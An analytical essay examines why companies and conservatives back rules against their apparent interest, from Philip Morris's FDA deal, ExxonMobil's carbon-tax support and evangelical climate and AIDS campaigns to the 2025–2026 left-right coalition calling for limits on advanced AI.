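*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) traces Philip Morris's reversal on regulation to its troubles in the 1990s. Tobacco executives had sworn before Congress that cigarettes were not addictive, the largest companies had agreed to pay the states $206 billion, and Philip Morris had lost $83 billion in stock market value in two years. The company expected regulation to make it respectable again, replace a patchwork of state and local rules, and discourage lawsuits and new competitors. It also thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to negotiate it with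 a Republican Congress.

Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill. If the law restricted advertising, less familiar brands would find it harder to win over Marlboro's smokers. Some critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Oneindia (2007), which quotes an analyst saying that Reynolds did not want to "be stuck at 10 per cent market share with Camel". Barker points out that less advertising would probably also mean fewer smokers, so Philip Morris might end up with a bigger share of a smaller market.

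Congress passed the law in June 2009. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, describe it as a compromise between tobacco control organisations and Philip Morris. The health groups won a good deal:

- The FDA gained general authority over tobacco products, including the power to reduce nicotine.
- Cigarette packets had to carry large graphic warnings.
- States could regulate tobacco advertising again, which federal law had prevented since the 1960s.

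In return, the law barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or removing all their nicotine, exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings, and gave the tobacco industry three nonvoting seats on the FDA's advisory committee. It also let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without the FDA approval that most new products would need. A tobacco control specialist quoted by Landman (2009) called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" because it protected existing cigarettes against newer and possibly less harmful products.

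The rivals' forecast was roughly right about market share. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, reported that Marlboro had a record 41.6 percent of US retail cigarette sales in 2008. The share was 42.8 percent in the second quarter of 2010, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *奧馳亞 (MO) 2010 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. By the third quarter of 2026, more than 17 years after Congress passed the law, it had slipped to 39.5 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). That was only about two points below Marlboro's share before the law.

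Marlboro was already dominant and might have remained so without the law, which means its stable share does not prove that the law froze the market. The law also did not protect the company from every kind of competition. Its cigarette shipments fell by an estimated 4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its brand of nicotine pouches was losing ground too.

The health groups that had worked for the compromise faced accusations from their own side. Other public health experts opposed the bill, and one told a Senate hearing that Congress could rename it the "Marlboro Protection Act". Vince Willmore of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the best-known of the groups behind the compromise, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris, but he still wanted the FDA to have the authority. In 2001, the campaign's leader, Matthew Myers, had called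 an earlier bill from the company a "sham".

The groups could reply that they had no better option. Similar bills had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008 without becoming law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), and Barker thought that no bill could succeed without Philip Morris. Glantz and colleagues disagree, pointing out that health groups overcame fierce industry opposition to win the laws that ended smoking on airline flights. They also argue that advocates negotiated the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and failed to ask for more after Democrats won in 2008. Advocates who bargain for a company's endorsement may be reluctant to reopen the deal when they no longer need the company's help.

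### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

The oil company ExxonMobil began publicly supporting a carbon tax in 2009. In 2017 it became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, a group that wanted to tax carbon dioxide emissions at $40 a ton and return the money to households. The plan would have replaced many existing climate regulations. It also included protection for companies from lawsuits over past emissions until the council dropped that provision in 2019.

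In June 2021, Unearthed, an investigative outlet run by Greenpeace UK, published a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy, who thought he was talking to a recruiter, said a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a "talking point". ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said the remarks did not represent the company's position.

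The council suspended ExxonMobil's membership that August, and the company called the decision disappointing and counterproductive. The council gave up the support of the largest American oil company to protect its own reputation. But ExxonMobil had already benefited from that reputation for four years, and the council acted only after outsiders had made the recording public.

McCoy may have exaggerated his cunning to impress a possible employer, so the recording does not settle what ExxonMobil's directors believed. But it does show why the public could learn so little from the endorsement. If Congress was not going to pass a carbon tax, a company could safely endorse one whether it wanted the tax or dreaded it.

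### Telling a credible endorsement from a tactical one

Company leaders may support the same rule for different reasons. Outsiders cannot observe those reasons directly, but they can look for conduct that would be expensive for a company that was only pretending to support the rule.

One sign of a sincere endorsement is costly action before the law requires it. In March 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, when the Montreal Protocol required only a 50 percent cut. The commitment was real, because it would have been hard to take back and it alarmed customers who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs. But DuPont sacrificed less than it seemed to. Its managers had already decided that their future lay in substitutes, and a manager at its British rival ICI said it had long been clear that CFCs were finished.

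Philip Morris ran advertisements against smoking, as its legal settlement with the states required. ExxonMobil pledged $1 million over two years to the Climate Leadership Council's campaigning arm. Its 2018 profit was about $20.8 billion, so the pledge equaled less than half an hour of that year's profit.

A sincere company should also lobby in private for what it supports in public. DuPont partly passes this test. It tried to persuade other chemical companies to accept limits on CFCs, and in 1991 its executives urged the government to speed up the phase-out. Yet it had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when officials proposed ten. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, also quotes the company's 1987 testimony that there was "no immediate crisis" to justify unilateral American rules.

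According to Barker, Philip Morris publicly criticised two early FDA bills while privately gathering support for them, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress. A company that hides its support for a rule probably expects to gain from the rule itself, while one that advertises its support and then does little for the rule, as McCoy's remarks suggest ExxonMobil did, probably wants only the credit.

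Companies in the same coalition can fail this test too. BP, another founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, spent about $13 million in 2018 to defeat a carbon fee in Washington state. BP objected that the measure was badly designed and exempted several large emitters. That may have been true, but a company that supports a policy in general and objects to each specific proposal is hard to distinguish from an opponent.

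The most useful sign is how a company treats the provisions that would hurt it most. Philip Morris wanted a federal law to shield it from some damages claims under state law. When a draft bill in 2000 left out the shield, its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports that the company's market research found 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. The bill therefore restricted what companies could tell consumers about FDA regulation. In his letter endorsing it in 2009, Altria's chief executive still had reservations about provisions that might restrict "truthful" statements about tobacco. Glantz and colleagues suspect that he wanted to be free to advertise that the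 FDA regulated his cigarettes.

Outsiders can usually check this while a bill is before Congress, because the provisions are public and companies often state their objections. Evidence about private lobbying tends to come out too late. The public learned of Philip Morris's hidden campaign from documents that lawsuits forced the industry to release, and of McCoy's opinions from a secret recording. An ally who wants timely proof of a company's sincerity could ask it to name the hardest provision in the bill and lobby for it openly.

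### Rules that profit a company and rules that harm the public

A company's sincerity does not show whether the rule it supports is good. The Montreal Protocol helped large chemical companies at the expense of small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes. It was also effective, with production and consumption of CFCs falling by more than 80 percent within a decade, according to Dugoua. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance behind it a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and advise environmentalists to look for companies that would gain from other rules.

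Such an alliance turned out differently in 1970, when health advocates worked with tobacco companies on the ban on cigarette advertising on American television and radio. Until then, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to carry free messages against smoking. Glantz and colleagues argue that these messages affected people more than the advertisements did, and that the industry wanted them gone. After the ban, the obligation lapsed and the companies moved their advertising elsewhere. By this account, the ban helped the companies by weakening the campaign against smoking, even though it looked like a defeat for them.

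To tell the two cases apart, one has to ask whether the rule reduced the harm, at what cost, and whether a different rule would have done better. One cannot answer these questions from the size of a company's profit. A government can also keep the rule and take back some of the profit, as Congress did in 1990 by taxing the windfall that DuPont and other producers stood to make as CFCs became scarce.

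Glantz and colleagues think that even a perfect tobacco law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing order and Philip Morris led the market. If they are right, a legislator who rejected every law that helped the leading company could not have regulated tobacco at all. Similarly, evidence that Anthropic would gain from an AI bill it supports is a good reason to read the bill more carefully and to look for a version that favours the company less, but it does not show that the public would be better off without the bill.

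## Conservatives who endorsed climate action and AIDS prevention

Conservatives who endorse a cause their friends see as liberal are more likely to lose than gain by it, unlike companies that back their own regulation, because those friends may decide they have changed sides. This risk makes their endorsement more credible to outsiders but can also make it useless, since campaigners usually recruit a conservative to reach other conservatives.

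### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

In the mid-2000s, American environmental groups hoped that the next president would support a law to limit carbon emissions. They would need Republican votes, because some Democrats from coal states were sure to oppose it. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) describes how the groups and their funders looked for unlikely messengers in business and among evangelical Christians, one of the most loyal Republican constituencies. One funder, Michael Northrup, said that it "can't just be environmental groups pushing for this stuff".

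The Evangelical Environmental Network, which several environmental foundations supported, launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative in Washington on 8 February 2006. Its 86 signers included the best-selling pastor Rick Warren and the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges, according to Resilience's *Evangelical leaders join global warming initiative* (2006). They wrote that climate change could kill millions of people this century, most of them poor, and asked the government to limit carbon dioxide emissions.

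They had some reason to expect a following. Christianity Today (2006) reported a poll in which 49 percent of politically conservative evangelicals agreed that people were causing global warming and must start dealing with it immediately. Jim Ball, the network's director, pointed out that no evangelical leaders had yet called the problem serious. He predicted that support would "shoot right up" once evangelicals were convinced.

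Other leaders moved quickly to prevent that. James Dobson of Focus on the Family, a powerful conservative ministry, did not sign, and neither did Richard Land, who ran the Southern Baptists' policy office. The theologian Calvin Beisner's Interfaith Stewardship Alliance organised the opposition. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing lists its rival statement, *A Call to Truth, Prudence, and Protection of the Poor*, and an open letter to the initiative's signers. Beisner had long argued that free markets do more for the poor than government control, so both camps claimed to be defending the poor. Conservative leaders also pressured individual signers, and some of them disowned the initiative or quietly backed away.

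Critics also attacked the initiative over its funding. Twelve days before the launch, the Hewlett Foundation had granted $475,000 for the initiative, which spent the money on advertising. Hewlett also gave millions of dollars to Planned Parenthood, the largest abortion provider in the United States. Baptist Press reported that the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue wanted the initiative to return the grant. Jim Jewell, the initiative's spokesman, replied that the signers opposed abortion and had played no part in accepting the money, which would at least "not be used to kill babies". He did not know whether anyone had looked into Hewlett's other grants beforehand.

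Most critics did not accuse the signers of lying. The Acton Institute (2006), a free-market religious think tank, said it feared that organisations hostile to the signers' beliefs were exploiting them. This accusation is hard to answer, because even a sincere signer can be used. The grant did bear on the endorsement's independence, since secular foundations had paid an organisation that collected the names. In 2015 Beisner's group was still publicising evangelical environmentalists' reliance on foundations that support abortion, as The Aquila Report's *World Magazine Exposes Evangelical Environmentalists' Growing Dependence on Green-Left Funding* (2015) shows. Humans First, which campaigns on AI, has also faced an attack on its funding.

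### Richard Cizik's resignation

The initiative's best-known champion was Richard Cizik, chief lobbyist of the National Association of Evangelicals, which Walter Kim represented at the Pro-Human Assembly in 2026. In March 2007, Dobson and 24 other conservative leaders asked the association to remove Cizik, though none of them belonged to it. Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007) quotes their complaint that his climate activism was "a threat to the unity and integrity" of the association. They also accused him of distracting evangelicals from moral questions that they thought more important, including abortion and gay marriage. The association's leader, Leith Anderson, who had also signed the climate statement, stood by Cizik.

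Cizik lost his job 21 months later, after a radio interview in December 2008. In the interview, he said that he was "shifting" on gay unions and now believed in civil unions, and that he had voted for Barack Obama in the primaries. He apologised and reaffirmed his opposition to gay marriage, but resigned the following week.

Bean and Teles present Cizik's departure as part of the backlash against climate activism. Anderson gave a different account in Christianity Today's *Richard Cizik Resigns from the National Association of Evangelicals* (2008). He said that outsiders had made the complaints in 2007, but this time the association's own members were unhappy, and that most of them cared more about marriage than about climate policy. The timing supports Anderson, although the climate dispute had probably already reduced goodwill toward Cizik. Charles Colson, a prominent evangelical, said Cizik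 had been moving away from mainstream evangelical belief for some time. Beisner claimed that Cizik's confusion about global warming had led to confusion about civil unions.

A conservative who breaks with his side on one issue can still be a conservative with an unusual opinion. If he breaks with it again, people may reinterpret the first break as an early sign that he was leaving. They then took Cizik's support for climate action more as a sign of his own politics than as evidence about the climate.

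Bean and Teles blame the initiative's failure on its reliance on prominent names. It could bring leaders together but had no organised base of churchgoers ready for a long fight. They add that rejecting the threat of climate change has since become a firmer part of evangelical identity. The initiative may have contributed to that by provoking an organised response, but Republicans in general were also turning against climate policy in those years. Hewlett also paid for the research project behind their study, though their criticism of environmental funders suggests that the funding did not lead them to write a flattering account.

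### Pope Francis and conservative Catholics

In June 2015, Pope Francis published an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, that described preventing the harms of climate change as a moral duty. Before the encyclical appeared, 62 percent of Catholic Democrats in the United States believed that people were causing climate change, compared with 24 percent of Catholic Republicans.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) drew on telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, about half before Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment came out and half after. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also found the Pope less credible on climate change. Some Catholic politicians had already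 suggested discounting the Church's views on the subject. Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator, said the Church would be better off "leaving science to scientists".

The differences were small, and people with strong opinions about the climate may have been more likely to notice the news. To check this, the researchers looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after publication. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more divided about climate change. People again adjusted their view of the Pope's credibility to fit their politics, although conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower their rating of him. There is therefore weak evidence that the encyclical pushed conservatives further from climate action, and somewhat better evidence that it made the Pope less credible to them.

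Landrum and colleagues found a similar pattern in another analysis of people interviewed before and after the encyclical's publication. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) reported that Catholics who knew of the encyclical gave the Pope no more credibility on climate change, on average, than those who did not. Non-Catholics who knew of it gave him more credibility on climate change as a moral issue affecting the poor. Liberal views raised his credibility and conservative views lowered it, and people accepted or rejected his message accordingly.

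Some results were more encouraging. YouGov's *Pope's encyclical on climate change may have changed some minds* (2015) found that some Catholics, and even some Republicans, had moved towards accepting human-caused climate change. But a government report on rising temperatures had produced a similar shift in January that soon faded. Jacobs's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* describes an experiment in which people who briefly saw a photograph of the Pope became more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, which is a weaker commitment than supporting a carbon limit.

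The Pope's message also reached few Catholics through the Church. In a July 2015 survey cited by Li and colleagues, 40 percent of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and only 23 percent of those, or about one in eleven of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. Many others learned of it from news coverage in which conservative commentators attacked it, so these studies provide little evidence of what a sustained effort by parish priests might have achieved.

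### C. Everett Koop and the AIDS report

Ronald Reagan chose C. Everett Koop, a children's surgeon and evangelical campaigner against abortion, as surgeon general in 1981. The surgeon general is the federal government's leading spokesman on public health. Liberals in Congress held up the appointment for eight months. AIDS also appeared in 1981, mainly among gay men and drug users. Koop's superiors kept him away from the subject until Reagan asked him to write a report on it.

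As Brier recounts in *Infectious Ideas*, a history of AIDS policy, White House officials expected Koop to emphasise marriage and morality. His October 1986 report instead recommended condoms and early sex education, and rejected compulsory testing and quarantine. According to the National Library of Medicine's *AIDS, the Surgeon General, and the Politics of Public Health*, Koop feared that Reagan's advisers would cut the passages on condoms. He gave the advisers numbered copies at a meeting and took them back at the end, supposedly to prevent leaks. In May 1988 he mailed an eight-page version to all 107 million American households, the largest mailing in the country's history.

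Koop's old allies turned on him. Time's *The Missionary Doctor* reports that the activists Paul Weyrich and Phyllis Schlafly accused him of representing "the homosexuals' views". Eleven sponsors boycotted a dinner in his honour, including presidential contenders Bob Dole and Jack Kemp. Gary Bauer, Reagan's domestic policy adviser, tried to stop him reprinting the report unless he removed the discussion of condoms, which Koop refused to do. Twenty years later, Weyrich and Bauer also signed the letter against Cizik, according to WorldWide Religious News' *Evangelical Body Stays Course on Warming*.

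Koop did not think he had changed. He kept telling audiences that abstinence and monogamy were the best protection, and he attributed his position to "scientific integrity and Christian compassion". Liberals such as Congressman Henry Waxman admitted they had misjudged him.

The National Library of Medicine credits Koop with doing more than any other official to move the AIDS debate from sexual morality to medical care and civil rights. It also counts it as a success that the country had 206,000 AIDS cases by the end of 1991, fewer than the 270,000 his report had projected. That difference is weak evidence of success, because the projection may have been too high and many people who fell ill by 1991 had caught the virus before the report came out.

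Koop had less influence over Congress. In October 1987 the Senate voted 94–2 for a proposal by Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, to ban sexually explicit material from AIDS education. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* (Padamsee, 2018) describes how the resulting restrictions, which lasted until 1992, made federally funded groups remove frank advice that public health experts considered effective. In 1988 Congress also banned federal funding for needle exchanges.

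### Jesse Helms and the global AIDS programme

Helms later became an unlikely ally. In February 2002 he told a conference of Christian AIDS activists that he had been "too lax too long" about the disease, according to CBS News' *Jesse Helms To Tackle AIDS* (2002). A month later, in *We Cannot Turn Away*, Helms (2002) proposed spending $500 million to stop mothers in poor countries from passing the virus to their babies, if private donors matched the money. He credited the evangelist Franklin Graham, whose charity had organised the conference, and the rock star Bono with helping him understand the problem. He later recalled for Time that he and Senator Bill Frist had secured $200 million.

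Helms's announcement was surprising, but it did not require him to break with his own side. Conservatives could accept his request much more easily than Koop's because it concerned medicine for pregnant women and did not require anyone to talk about condoms or gay sex. Helms thought of AIDS in Africa as a matter of poverty, not homosexuality, according to The Root's *A Culture Warrior's Impact on AIDS in Africa*. His article apologised for neglecting the epidemic abroad but took back nothing he had said about gay Americans. He was also 80 and about to retire, so he had little to lose.

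In January 2003, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad through the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). The House passed the bill by 375 votes to 41, according to Voteview's *108th Congress > House > Vote 157* (2003), and it became law in May. *The Politics of PEPFAR* (2007) describes Helms and Frist, a doctor who had become the Senate's Republican leader, as crucial to the programme's support in Congress. Liberal Democrats had wanted more action for years, and the Congressional Black Caucus had asked Bush in a 2002 letter for a larger programme. Bono thought the mixture of supporters helped, because the administration was used to rock stars and student activists but "nervous of soccer moms and church folk".

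Conservatives won concessions in return. By 220 votes to 197, they secured a rule reserving at least a third of prevention funds for programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. Religious groups also gained the right to refuse to distribute condoms. However, the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, reports that conservatives failed to extend existing restrictions on abortion-related work to the AIDS money. Many public health advocates disliked the concessions, but prevention was expected to receive only about a fifth of the money, and most of the rest would pay for treatment and care.

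The unlikely allies deserve only part of the credit for PEPFAR. Drug prices had fallen sharply, Uganda had shown that a poor country could reduce infections, and Bush was personally committed. The Conversation's *Grassroots AIDS activists fought for and won affordable HIV treatments* gives more weight to activists who had spent years demanding medicines for poor countries. By spring 2007, the administration counted 822,000 people on treatment in PEPFAR's target countries, although almost half of them received it through an international fund to which the United States contributed. Christianity Today's *When Politics Saved 25 Million Lives* gives a much larger figure for the programme's later benefits. PEPFAR outlasted Bush's presidency by many years, though President Trump's freeze on foreign aid disrupted its work in 2025.

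The alliance did not extend to AIDS in the United States. Padamsee finds that funding for domestic programmes stayed roughly flat under Bush, while the government promoted abstinence and removed information about condoms from its websites.

### Why the AIDS coalition achieved more

The AIDS coalition needed votes in Congress for a spending programme abroad, and could win them without changing what Republicans thought about AIDS in America. Climate campaigners, however, needed conservatives to accept expensive rules at home. The ratings below are judgments about how far each of three common explanations applies.

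| Ally | Was the issue already partisan? | Did the ally keep authority with conservatives? | Did the request fit conservative values? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cizik and the climate initiative | Partly | No | Disputed | No federal limits on carbon; organised opposition |
| Pope Francis | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Little change in opinion |
| Koop | Partly | No | Disputed | National information campaign, with limits from Congress |
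| Helms | Much less, for AIDS abroad | Yes | Yes | Helped build support for the $15 billion programme |

Polarisation explains the Pope's difficulty in 2015 better than it explains the initiative's failure in 2006. By 2015, most Republicans had a party position on climate change. In 2006, nearly half of conservative evangelicals still wanted immediate action, and Northrup remembered many Republicans as open to the science. The initiative's opponents helped to create the party position that later allies had to oppose. Americans' party loyalties on AI were still weak in autumn 2026, so the issue was more like climate change in 2006 than in 2015.

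Koop is the main challenge to the idea that an ally must keep authority with his own side. He lost many conservative friends but still reached every household, because he held federal office and Congress had ordered the mailing. He needed conservatives' cooperation only where policy depended on their votes, and there he often lost. Cizik's influence, by contrast, depended on evangelicals' willingness to let him speak for them. Donald Trump could survive being booed for recommending vaccines because he remained the leader of his party. Steve Bannon has no office from which to regulate AI, so his value to advocates depends, like Cizik's, on whether his audience keeps listening.

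Helms succeeded partly because treating sick mothers and babies fit the values of churches that already ran charities abroad. But a request does not fit a group's values just because an ally says it does. Cizik spoke of caring for God's creation and Koop of Christian compassion, and their opponents also used Christian arguments.

The two causes differed more clearly in how much they threatened other Republicans' interests. Carbon limits threatened energy companies and the belief in free markets that helped hold the party together. Bean and Teles consider this enough to explain the strength of the backlash. The AIDS programme cost taxpayers money but threatened no major Republican industry. Large drug companies lobbied for it, and at first the administration would pay only for brand-name medicines. Limits on advanced AI would hurt chipmakers and technology investors with close ties to the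 Trump administration, so conservatives who support such limits face a problem more like Cizik's than Helms's.

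## The left-right coalition on AI and the case of Humans First

Jesse Helms kept the trust of other conservatives when he took up AIDS as a cause, but Richard Cizik lost it after he took up climate change. Conservatives who call for limits on AI risk losing that trust too, and many have made the call in letters or at events that AI safety groups organised. Critics have often said more about those groups than about the conservatives.

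Two organisations arranged the coalition's four main public steps.

| Date | Event | Organiser | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| January–March 2026 | New Orleans meeting and Pro-Human AI Declaration | Future of Life Institute | 33 principles on human control, children, liability and concentrated power |
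| May 2026 | Letter from more than 60 Trump allies | Humans First | Mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models before release |
| September 2026 | Pro-Human Assembly | Future of Life Institute | Faster action from Washington, with no shared bill |

### The superintelligence statement

Some conservatives were already unhappy with AI policy in summer 2025, when a bill in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the measure would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. A leading figure in Trump's movement called the AI industry's work one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

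On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signers. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

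The signers did not need to agree on why superintelligence was dangerous, and someone worried only about jobs could sign in good faith. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reports that the statement's introduction named concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) treated Bannon's support as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right, while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts under Trump. One broadcaster is weak evidence of a trend, but Bannon had his own reasons for signing the institute's document, and he went on warning his audience about AI and jobs on his programme, *War Room*.

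### The closed meeting in New Orleans

Three months later, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them after trying out the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan.

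Church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and progressive organisers agreed surprisingly quickly. They opposed, for example, legal personhood for AI and companies profiting from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. At least 94 percent of those attending approved each principle in the final text.

That figure is weak evidence of national agreement, because the Future of Life Institute chose who attended. According to the biographies it put online, the participants included two staff members of the conservative Heritage Foundation and Joe Allen of *War Room*, but many more came from progressive groups such as Demand Progress, the Roosevelt Institute and Progressive Democrats of America. About a dozen were the institute's own employees, including the leader of its work with religious groups, who described those groups as useful "for building bipartisan momentum".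 The organisers plainly set out to assemble a politically mixed coalition.

The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles. Eighty percent preferred AI with humans in charge and strong oversight, while 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The poll is better evidence of wide agreement than the vote of an invited audience, although the first option sounds so reasonable that few people would choose the second.

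Nobody from the AI industry was invited. The institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had produced 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such gatherings, and that leaving them out this time was "a very deliberate design choice".

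The resulting text is better evidence against the capture charge than Bannon's signature. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for developers to be liable for inadequate safety controls, for an end to government bailouts of AI companies, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. It also includes a principle headed "No Regulatory Capture". The liability matters more than the heading because it would fall on Anthropic as well as its competitors.

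### One declaration for two audiences

The institute released the declaration on 4 March 2026. The announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies as supporters. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, and so did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The institute was already spending up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign in five states.

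The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signers. They include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, although the institute kept the industry out of the drafting.

Signing commits an organisation or person to fairly little, because signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles and can reject some of them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, added a separate statement that put workers' rights at the centre and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The Future of Life Institute at first listed the AFL-CIO itself as a signatory and had to correct this.

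Supporters have also presented the declaration in different ways. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said in the announcement that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), by the progressive campaign group Ekō, says that billionaires such as Musk and Altman are treating the world as a laboratory and making the rich richer. Both appeals may be sincere, but they rest partly on grievances that have little to do with whether a particular model is safe.

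### The letter from Trump's allies

On 18 May, more than 60 allies of Trump asked him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, they argued that systems that could help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserved the same care as nuclear technology and aviation. Some administration officials supported testing, but even they had backed away from requiring approval.

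Humans First organised the letter. Bannon and the group's chair, Amy Kremer, signed it, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that dozens of pastors and regional activists did too. But the signatories also included Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Both may be sincere conservatives, but their support for AI safety rules is unsurprising because they work for AI safety groups.

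This letter is better evidence about one particular policy than the declaration is, because its signers endorsed a specific and costly power for the government while the White House wanted light regulation. They also praised Trump's leadership and asked him to act, which made it easier to disagree with his advisers without breaking with him.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

By the time Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly four months later, Trump had called the danger a hoax. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", then called the president's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Shepard and Birnbaum report that Bannon followed him on stage and praised his summary of the risk. Bannon added that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion" of the president but were trying to rise above partisanship.

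Not every speaker avoided party politics. Before the event, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi (2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*) that she hoped Democratic politicians would call for making safety as important as innovation, which she thought could "turn the tide" in the midterm elections. A Republican critic could quote her as proof that the coalition served Democrats. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, hoped that both parties would see AI as a central issue.

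### Religious leaders

Catholics and evangelicals took part in all of these efforts. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI, signed the October statement. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the March declaration, and pastors signed the May letter. Kim and Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone spoke at the assembly. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical.

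The pope's warning is the most independent of these, because an encyclical is a statement of the Church's own teaching and no campaign group invited him to sign it. The Future of Life Institute has staff who build relationships with religious leaders, so some of the other endorsements might not have happened without the institute. Those endorsements can still be sincere, because many pastors have their own reasons to worry about chatbots that imitate friends and counsellors.

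Joe Allen's reason is more theological. He argues that transhumanism should trouble Christians because it treats human invention as able to supersede God's creation. A believer who accepts this argument might object to superintelligence without expecting a catastrophe, even if engineers could control it perfectly. The October statement would let the ban end once scientists and the public were satisfied, but someone who thinks the project is blasphemous would want a permanent ban.

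If AI becomes a partisan issue, Leo could also lose credibility with some conservative Catholics, as Pope Francis did over climate change.

### Where the allies disagree

The allies broadly agree that people should stay in control of AI, that companies should answer for the harm they cause, and that a few billionaires should not make the decisions. They disagree about who should act and what should happen next. Sanders was preparing a bill with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, while Bannon preferred to rely on Trump's executive powers.

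Sanders and Bannon are furthest apart on China. Curi reports that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before regulating AI at home. These plans conflict, since Xi would have less reason to sign a treaty with a government that was trying to shut his country out of the industry. Both men could still support a law requiring American companies to test their models.

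In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that combined stronger AI guardrails with limits on exports and visas, according to Gold (2026), *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. The visa restrictions may appeal to Bannon's listeners, but many of the progressive groups that signed the declaration would be hard to persuade to support them.

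Protecting children divides the allies less obviously, because they can agree on the goal and still split over the personal data collected to do it. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's consent for a child to have an account with a chatbot companion. Spitfire News, which covered one of the group's meetings from a progressive viewpoint, objected that such a rule would probably force adults to prove their age with identity documents. Nearly everyone at that meeting had raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance.

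Many of the allies also do not share the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* makes this point about the declaration's signers, and cites research by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety marketing group, in which the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. The October statement mentioned extinction in its introduction. The March declaration never mentions it, which probably made the declaration easier to sign.

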